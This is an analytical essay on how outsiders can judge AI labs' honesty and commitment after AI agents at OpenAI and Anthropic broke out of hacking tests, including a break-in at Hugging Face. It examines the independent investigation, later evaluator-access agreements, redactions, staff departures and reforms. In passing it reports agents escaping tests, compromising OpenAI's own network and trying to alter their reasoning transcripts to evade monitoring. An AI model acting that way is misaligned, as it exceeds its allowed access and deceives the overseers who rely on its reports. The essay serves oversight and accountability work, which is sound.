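Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their chimneys. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors reported many readings just below the limit.

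A clean audit was therefore almost no evidence that a plant was keeping to the limit. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those were breaking the limit. An outsider who knew the true average should have put the chance that a plant was breaking the limit at 59% before reading its audit, and at least 56% after seeing that it had passed.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites. The four changes were introduced together, so the main comparison can't show how much each contributed.

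An audit can be useful even when the audited firm pays for it. Firms usually pay for workplace safety certification, which has been associated with fewer injuries in the United States and fewer severe accidents in Denmark. But no outside body assigns investigators to AI labs or rechecks part of their work. The labs decide whom to invite, so an investigator who annoys a lab may lose access to it, much as an auditor in Gujarat might have lost a client.

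### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra, who worked for the evaluator METR, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Greenblatt, a researcher on contract to METR from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the investigators' terms in detail.

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and on 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the models' behaviour. Finding that it had would shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

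All seven questions were about the models and their behaviour, not what OpenAI's staff had known or done. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The alert of 27 June, after which staff let the test continue, fell within the investigation's dates, but none of the questions covered it.

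An outsider can therefore learn a lot about the models from this investigation but little about OpenAI's competence or commitment. The investigation does help clarify how OpenAI instructed the models, which OpenAI had left open. According to the investigators, OpenAI told the models to use only a specified vulnerability and said they would fail if they used another approach. So OpenAI doesn't seem to have told them to win by any means, though the exact wording hasn't been published.

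The investigators also support OpenAI's revised explanation of the models' motive. But OpenAI drew partly on their work when it wrote its own report, so outsiders should give this agreement less weight than they would if the two reports were independent.

The investigators' access was short, but it grew. OpenAI first offered them two days on site, then invited them back for two more visits of two days each. They began with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts.

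The investigators also tested whether transcripts were missing by taking 100 random messages that the agents had exchanged and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, though some transcripts had gaps. A lab would find it hard to hide many transcripts from such a check. But OpenAI also supplied the messages, and the investigators did not carefully check its estimate of how complete that set was.

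The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a common term in the messages meant a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent. If the investigation had ended after two days, the published report would have contained that mistake.

Even six days were far too few for three people to read the material, since each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, most of them extremely long. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They also couldn't run experiments on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI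 had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. Credits are a weak financial incentive because they can't be used to pay salaries, but they show how much the investigators depended on OpenAI's help. The company also raised the limit on how much text they could process per minute tenfold over the three visits and switched off filters that had interfered with the analysis.

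OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments.

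### The investigators' admission

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they admit that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their factual claims and their conclusions on the seven questions. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

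Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They asked why nobody outside OpenAI had investigated the models' compromise of the company's own network, which continued after 13 July. They also objected to using a model from the incident to analyse the incident. Some argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, since OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. They thought OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. One proposed remedy was to give a neutral body the kind of access that American air accident investigators have, by law if necessary.

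The critics are right about the terms, but this doesn't make the facts in the report unreliable. Hugging Face held its own records of the attack, and several states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents, so a false statement could have come to light. The investigators also volunteered an admission that damages their own standing, which is evidence of their candour. The report's emphasis and tone are less reliable, because nobody can check them against a record and the investigators have said that outside considerations influenced the drafting. Outsiders should give a lot of weight to the report's account of events and very little to its compliments.

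OpenAI deserves some credit for the return visits. If 40% of candid labs and 25% of others would have invited the investigators back twice and given them over four times as many transcripts, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, which would raise a 50% estimate that OpenAI is candid to about 62%. The narrow scope lowers that estimate, because a lab with nothing to fear about its staff's decisions would have had less reason to exclude them from the investigation.

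### Newer access agreements

By September, Anthropic had arranged for METR to investigate its own four break-ins with wide access to the records. METR doesn't seem to have published a report from that investigation by early December 2026, although it published three other assessments of Anthropic in October and November. METR and Redwood published a report only four weeks after reaching an agreement with OpenAI. The Anthropic investigation may be taking longer because it is more thorough, or because the parties are still discussing redactions. Until METR publishes its report, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its September account. Anthropic should get modest credit for announcing the investigation, since outsiders would now notice if the report never came.

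Anthropic went further the next month. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that the six evaluators can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. They also have company computers and desks, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analyses.

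OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same level of access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports that view, describing Transluce's access as not comparable to an employee's.

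| Investigation | People and time | Access | Lab's power over the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Three people, six days | Data that OpenAI supplied, talks with nine researchers | Could redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | Can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
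| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | A few models and selected internal tests | Can ask for redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, have different purposes. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It can set its own priorities within that run, and a second assessment will test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it than from an assessment written for them.

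The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce had found that model's faults before the attack, these terms would have allowed it to tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, which helps outsiders only if they trust the committee to act.

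Other terms are better. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, though it covers the cost of computing and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and it will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Outsiders can then treat a refusal as evidence against the lab, because a lab with something to hide has more reason to refuse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

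Conversations with staff remain a weak point. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with that person. An employee with a complaint about management would probably hesitate to contact them.

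Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx thinks these conversations matter because staff can point out what investigators have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

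In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. The two sides dispute the reasons, but whatever they were, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell outsiders.

### A review that disagreed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show what outsiders can gain from an evaluator willing to disagree with a lab. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not accept the argument, which relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low only because better evidence had appeared since, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

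METR agreed with Anthropic's answer, which was probably correct, but found that the lab had reached it by poor reasoning. The finding about reasoning is more useful to outsiders than the agreement, because a lab that reasons poorly may get the next answer wrong. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what the lab had changed under criticism.

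The terms of these reviews have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Anthropic's restraint is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would never have seen a vetoed review.

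In November, METR reviewed another part of the August report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a lab's models greatly speed up the development of better models, the lab could lose control of the process before its safeguards catch up. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold to give early warning of this. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a lab crosses the threshold when its models' abilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference.

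METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR could say this because it had read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

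Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to a threshold the company had set itself. This counts slightly against its candour. However, Anthropic had given METR the private version and did not use its redaction right to suppress the comparison, which counts at least as much in its favour.

### Conclusions without the evidence

METR published a broader study of the same subject on the same day. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

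But readers can't see a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

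Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research could make the problem worse if rivals copied them. But such details also have commercial value, and outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial interest decided each redaction. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

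Cotra had criticised such arrangements six weeks earlier. Many proposals for outside oversight would have evaluators verify a lab's claims, such as that a model is safe enough to use. Cotra considers this valuable but premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to pass the test. An evaluator who certified a vague claim on such evidence would add little more than a second opinion.

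Cotra would rather have investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could judge the reasoning for themselves. Cotra sees three main benefits in this approach.

Competitors could learn from each other's safety work. Sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult, so they mostly learn about each other from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy a method. Scientists outside the industry could also take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster progress than the labs' employees do.

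The third benefit is that outsiders could check the investigators' work. A lab can choose friendly investigators, and few people will notice if they publish only a verdict. Other experts can identify poor work if the investigators also publish their evidence and methods. In Gujarat, engineers checked for poor work by repeating the measurements. No second team repeats METR's work inside an AI lab, so published evidence is the nearest substitute.

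The Hugging Face investigation only partly met this standard. Cotra, who helped carry it out, thinks a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as the investigators. The investigators described their methods at length but did not publish their code or the instructions they gave their AI assistants. Those instructions matter because the assistants did most of the reading.

Cotra's argument is strongest for broad questions about how dangerous AI is. People judging a single lab often have narrower questions, and simple verification can answer some of them. An investigator with access to the right records could confirm when OpenAI's leaders first heard about the warnings in May, or whether Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it said it did. The answers would be informative even if the records stayed secret, as long as the investigator had nothing to lose by reporting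 an unfavorable answer.

Published evidence also has to reach people who can use it. The day after METR's November study appeared, Cotra, who had neither worked on it nor seen the redacted parts, compared the public version with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold. In the document it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Most customers and legislators couldn't make that comparison, but they can look for experts who have made it and don't depend on the lab for access.

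## What the lab does in the months afterwards

Whatever investigators find, the lab decides what to change. It usually announces reforms within weeks, while journalists and officials are still watching, and has to keep funding them after they stop. AI labs are too new for anyone to have measured how well they sustain reforms, but researchers have studied the question in older industries.

### Do organisations learn from accidents?

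Rocket launches suit this kind of research because failures are fairly common and hard to hide. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 (about 9%) failed. They used a statistical model to estimate each launch's chance of failing, as strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* explains. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail on a later launch than organisations that had not. The researchers found little sign that organisations learned from their successes.

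Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations still had 89% of the knowledge they had gained from failures but only 34% of what they had gained from successes. If knowledge fades at a constant rate, half of what they learned from a failure would remain after about six years, and half of what they learned from a success after about eight months. The comparison may overstate how much organisations learn from failure, though, because those that gave up after a disaster launched nothing more, and those that carried on may have been better all along.

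Organisations learned much less from near misses. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA barely investigated. A few months later the same kind of accident destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai said the responses differed because people regarded the Atlantis flight as a success and the Columbia flight as a failure (*Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, University of Colorado Denver, 2010).

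OpenAI's response to the warning signs in May looks similar, since no outsider had complained and the tests went on. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) calls this kind of event a "spurious success", meaning a faulty process happened to produce an acceptable result. The lab could hardly ignore the Hugging Face break-in, so its response to its next harmless incident will reveal more about whether it has learned than its response to the break-in did.

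A long run of failures doesn't guarantee improvement either. Dahlin and colleagues point out that over about 25 years the risk of dying in a car accident fell by half and the risk of train accidents by 70%, while hospital errors showed little or no improvement. They argue that people need information and time to analyse a failure, a reason to act on the answer, and the skill to do so. Leaders who punish mistakes weaken the reason to act. The need for time is a reason to pause work after an incident, even if the pause itself fixes nothing.

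The type of failure matters too. *Firms learn more from 'knowledge-gap' failures than mere 'slip-ups,' says study* (2024) describes research by Gopesh Anand and colleagues on drug and medical device recalls. Firms learned more when a failure exposed something they hadn't understood than when somebody had slipped up. Anand warns against "superficial 'Band-Aid' solutions" that leave the root cause alone. OpenAI's models got out partly through software flaws nobody had known about. Anthropic's got out because somebody left a connection open, a kind of mistake that an organisation can fix quickly and still repeat later.

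### How quickly attention fades

Technical knowledge may last for years, but managers' attention seems to drift sooner. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) develops this idea from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tests it on every firm that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004.

UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 firms had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add the strongest type of warning to its label. Those firms then applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles about new clinical trials. These changes wore off with time. The researchers found no firm that kept a strong focus on both safety and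 innovation at the same time.

These measure attention, and a firm can run more trials without selling safer drugs. Regulators may also have demanded some of the extra trials. But the increase extended to products unrelated to the error, which suggests that managers' priorities did shift for a while.

Polidoro explains the fading in an article that Fernando Fischmann's *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016) reproduces. The public finds other things to worry about. After a quiet period, managers come to believe the problem is under control. People who remember the accident leave, and new executives arrive with other goals. The firm gradually stops requiring someone to show that a launch is safe, and goes ahead unless someone has shown that it is dangerous.

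The launch and drug studies are compatible, since a technical repair can stay in place long after management has stopped paying attention to the problem. For AI labs, this suggests watching two kinds of reform separately. A lab is likely to keep a safeguard it has built into its software, because removing it takes work, but a reform that depends on someone being willing to stop a valuable training run is much more likely to lapse.

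### BP after Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 170. BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, and the panel reported in January 2007.

The Baker Panel found that BP had mistaken an improving rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, for a sign that its refineries were safe. Injury rates couldn't reveal the weaknesses in its process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks. Morrow and colleagues, who surveyed nuclear plant staff, also found a plant's injury rate uninformative.

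BP accepted all the panel's recommendations and agreed to have an independent expert monitor its progress. A new chief executive, Tony Hayward, took over in 2007 and promised to focus on safety "like a laser". In October 2009 the regulator OSHA proposed a record fine of $87 million, largely because BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to correct after the explosion. BP disputed this.

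Six months later, on 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven workers and destroying the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP was leasing. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious personal injury. Polidoro notes that, according to later court rulings, BP had kept cutting costs despite the risks.

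BP's reforms may have been real but limited. The Baker Panel had examined five American refineries, and the rig belonged to a different part of the business. BP had applied the lesson most directly where the accident had happened, and even there regulators thought the work was unfinished after four and a half years. An AI lab could make the same mistake by securing its hacking tests and leaving other internal uses of its models as they were. Anthropic has described doing something similar when it spent the spring strengthening its security but overlooked evaluations, particularly those that outside partners ran.

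### What an apology is worth

The lab will have apologised long before anyone can tell whether its reforms have worked. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) tested how apologies affect trust. Participants acted as managers hiring an accountant and watched an interview in which the candidate was accused over an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. For some participants, the accusation was that the candidate had not known the rules, and for others it was that the candidate had broken them deliberately. The candidate then either apologised or denied responsibility.

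An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was about integrity. In a second experiment, participants later received evidence of guilt or innocence, and trust recovered better if the candidate's earlier answer had matched that evidence.

The participants never saw the candidate do any work, so the apology changed their trust without giving them any evidence that the candidate's conduct had changed. A lab that wants forgiveness therefore also has a reason to describe its failure as one of competence and apologise for it, whether or not that description is accurate. OpenAI wrote in August that the Hugging Face incident "should never have occurred", but a lab that had knowingly taken a shortcut could have published the same sentence.

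### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI delayed a model's release before it announced most of its reforms. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay on 7 August. Astra had played no part in the break-in, and this was possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking ability. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs had resumed by 18 August but the largest planned run of reinforcement learning had not.

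Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had stopped outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause.

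The table sorts the main reforms by who could confirm them and what they cost the lab.

| Reform | Who could confirm it | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays Astra | Anyone who watches release dates, though not the reason | High while it lasts |
| OpenAI pauses training, then holds back its largest run | Staff and assessors inside the company | High, and rising with time |
| OpenAI requires monitoring of the reasoning of its stronger models when they use tools in training and tests | METR, which is due to assess the monitoring | Computing power and some delay |
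| OpenAI staff must stop an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Staff and assessors with access to the alerts | Low until an alert interrupts something valuable |
| OpenAI trains models to stop safely when a task is broken | Outside testers, in part | Low, since customers want this too |
| Anthropic suspends risky training environments | Staff and assessors inside the company | High, but most had resumed by 31 August |
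| Anthropic installs a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test | Staff and assessors inside the company | Moderate |
| Anthropic sets rules for partners that test its unreleased models | The partners | Low, since partners do much of the work |
| Anthropic plans a METR review of its incidents | Anyone, once METR publishes | Low to announce, possibly high afterwards |

The public can't see most of the expensive reforms. Outsiders don't have to assume these are fictitious, because hundreds of employees would know if a lab had announced a pause and carried on training. But a real pause can still be smaller than it sounds, and only someone with access to the training schedule could tell.

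The pauses are also weaker evidence of commitment than their cost suggests. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, so even a lab that didn't care about Hugging Face would have wanted to stop and repair its systems. Questions from prosecutors and journalists were another reason to pause. If 60% of committed labs and 35% of others would have paused in that position, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7, enough to raise a 50% estimate of commitment to 63%. Anthropic's pause is slightly weaker evidence, because OpenAI had already announced one and silence would have looked bad.

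The cost of the Astra delay to OpenAI is harder to establish than its dates. OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales but stayed near the front. By mid-November it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the length of a delay matters less than whether a lab gives itself "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard. Axios added that nothing guarantees either lab will do so.

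For comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, requested $100 million of computing power to build defences, along with the details of the hack for others to study. A grant of that size would be easy for outsiders to confirm and of little commercial use to OpenAI, so it would be better evidence than most of the reforms in the table.

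#### Do the reforms address the causes?

Some of the changes plainly address what went wrong. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board during the incident. In its rules, Anthropic now tells partners to confirm that a task is solvable before setting it, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

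The monitoring is harder to assess. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so they should do well on this case.

The system reads a model's written reasoning, so it also depends on that reasoning being honest. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI as saying that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to alter their reasoning transcripts. Anthropic has also disclosed that it accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid this because it could teach models to hide their actual reasoning.

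In late September, about a month after publishing its reforms, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training a second time. Suppose outsiders would hear of a new escape within a month at 10% of labs whose reforms were working and at 30% of labs whose reforms weren't. The news is then three times as likely if the reforms weren't working, which lowers a 50% estimate that they were to 25%. Better monitoring also finds more escapes, so the true ratio may be closer to even. The second pause at least shows that OpenAI was still willing to stop training.

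#### Reforms from before the incidents

Anthropic's August post also describes work from the spring. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped developing most new product features.

This work came before the July incidents, so it can't count as learning from them. It is arguably better evidence of commitment, because no scandal was forcing Anthropic to act. But the company described the work in detail only when it needed to defend itself, and a lab will naturally choose to talk about its best months. The work also shows that spending doesn't guarantee competence. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

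### What insiders reveal

Employees can see the training schedule, the alerts and the meetings, so their behaviour, though easy to misread, is some of the best evidence of whether the lab is keeping promises that outsiders can't check.

By mid-August, several people responsible for safety or ethics at OpenAI had recently left. Axios lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led work on mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. These departures are weak evidence of what those people thought, because people change jobs for many reasons and senior AI staff get a lot of offers. Four in a short period still deserve some weight, mainly because Polidoro's account of forgetting begins with people leaving.

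A resignation with a stated reason is more informative. In September the engineer Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a public post calling for a pause in AI development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. ABC News reports that AI companies used the post to advertise their own safety work. Coxon objected to the whole industry's direction, so his objection is more relevant to how dangerous AI is than to whether Anthropic is worse than its rivals.

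Researchers have also left Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work for METR. The move probably costs them money, which suggests they think outside scrutiny is worthwhile. It doesn't show that they distrust their old employer, and some may have moved because the labs had started to give METR access. METR gains people who know where a lab keeps its records, but it should say whether these hires still own shares in the lab.

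#### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives two accounts of what happened in October. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

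The three researchers reject this account and say that the company put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that communicating with METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals might have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a legitimate rule about which documents can be shared externally, and a researcher may break it while doing what outsiders would want. Outsiders could better judge between the accounts if they knew whether the rule existed in writing beforehand, whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar breaches, and what METR had received. OpenAI could release the researchers from confidentiality on those points at little risk to its technology. A refusal would count modestly against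 its candour.

Whoever is right, Dahlin and colleagues' finding about punitive leaders suggests that other employees may now report fewer problems. Outsiders should therefore be less reassured by a lack of reports from OpenAI than they would have been in September.

#### Fears at both labs

On 24 November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that these models, far more powerful than the public ones, were hard to contain. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't by itself make it safe, and that the company might slow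 down or hold back.

These employees are credible because many of them own shares that would lose value if their employer stopped releasing models. But they spoke anonymously, "many" could mean dozens or hundreds, and a reporter looking for worried employees will find them. The report also describes both labs similarly, so it lowers confidence in both labs' competence without helping anyone choose between them. It is weaker evidence about their commitment, which will depend on what they do with the models their employees fear.

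### Why silence may mean nothing

Some former employees stay silent because they signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise the company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign lifelong agreements of this kind and keep them secret. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about this threat, and the company released most former staff from the agreements. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it wouldn't enforce them against people with safety concerns.

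Such agreements reduce what outsiders can learn from people who leave a lab. Suppose that 20% of people leaving a careful lab have serious concerns, compared with 60% of those leaving a careless one, and that half of those with concerns speak up if they haven't signed an agreement but only 5% do if they have.

| | Careful lab | Careless lab | Likelihood ratio for "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaver stays silent, no agreement | 90% | 70% | 1.29 |
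| Leaver stays silent, agreement signed | 99% | 97% | 1.02 |
| Leaver criticises, no agreement | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Leaver criticises, agreement signed | 1% | 3% | 0.33 |

If ten people leave and each independently decides to stay silent, the combined ratio is about 12 without agreements and only 1.2 with them. The agreements make criticism ten times rarer but no less informative.

Secret agreements are worse, because outsiders keep treating silence as reassuring. Anyone who thought better of OpenAI before May 2024 because so few former employees complained should have stopped counting that silence in its favor when the agreements came to light. They also had reason to wonder about other labs, and whether they had similar agreements. A lab that wants credit for its former employees' silence can publish its standard leaving agreement and confirm in writing that it has no others. Even then,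 fear of losing friends or future work will keep some people quiet.

### When to look again

Good intentions are easy to show in the first month, so most labs will pass an early check whether or not they are committed. The invented figures below show how the value of checking changes over time. Each row assumes a 50% chance, before the check, that the lab is committed. The check is whether the lab is still keeping an expensive reform.

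| Time since the lab's announcement | Committed labs still keeping it | Other labs still keeping it | New estimate if kept | New estimate if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Six months | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| One year | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |

The rows replace one another and shouldn't be multiplied together, because a lab that keeps a reform for a year has also kept it for six months.

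**At 30 days**, outsiders can check whether the lab has contacted the victims, stopped the activity that caused the incident, published a dated list of reforms and named somebody responsible for each. Vague reforms are a bad sign at this stage because nobody can tell later whether the lab dropped them. OpenAI had announced its pause by then and published its technical report on day 36. Anthropic published its reforms on day 32. Both results are respectable but, for the reasons in the table, only weak evidence of trustworthiness.

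**At six months** (late January 2027 for both labs), the deadlines and exceptions matter more. METR's report on Anthropic's incidents should be out, or Anthropic and METR should have explained the delay. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI should be over. If OpenAI has restarted its largest training run, it should have published the evidence of alignment it said it was waiting for. Outsiders can also compare each lab's current rules with the August versions, since a lab can weaken a rule by changing which models the rule covers. OpenAI's monitoring requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which by January should include nearly every important model OpenAI trains.

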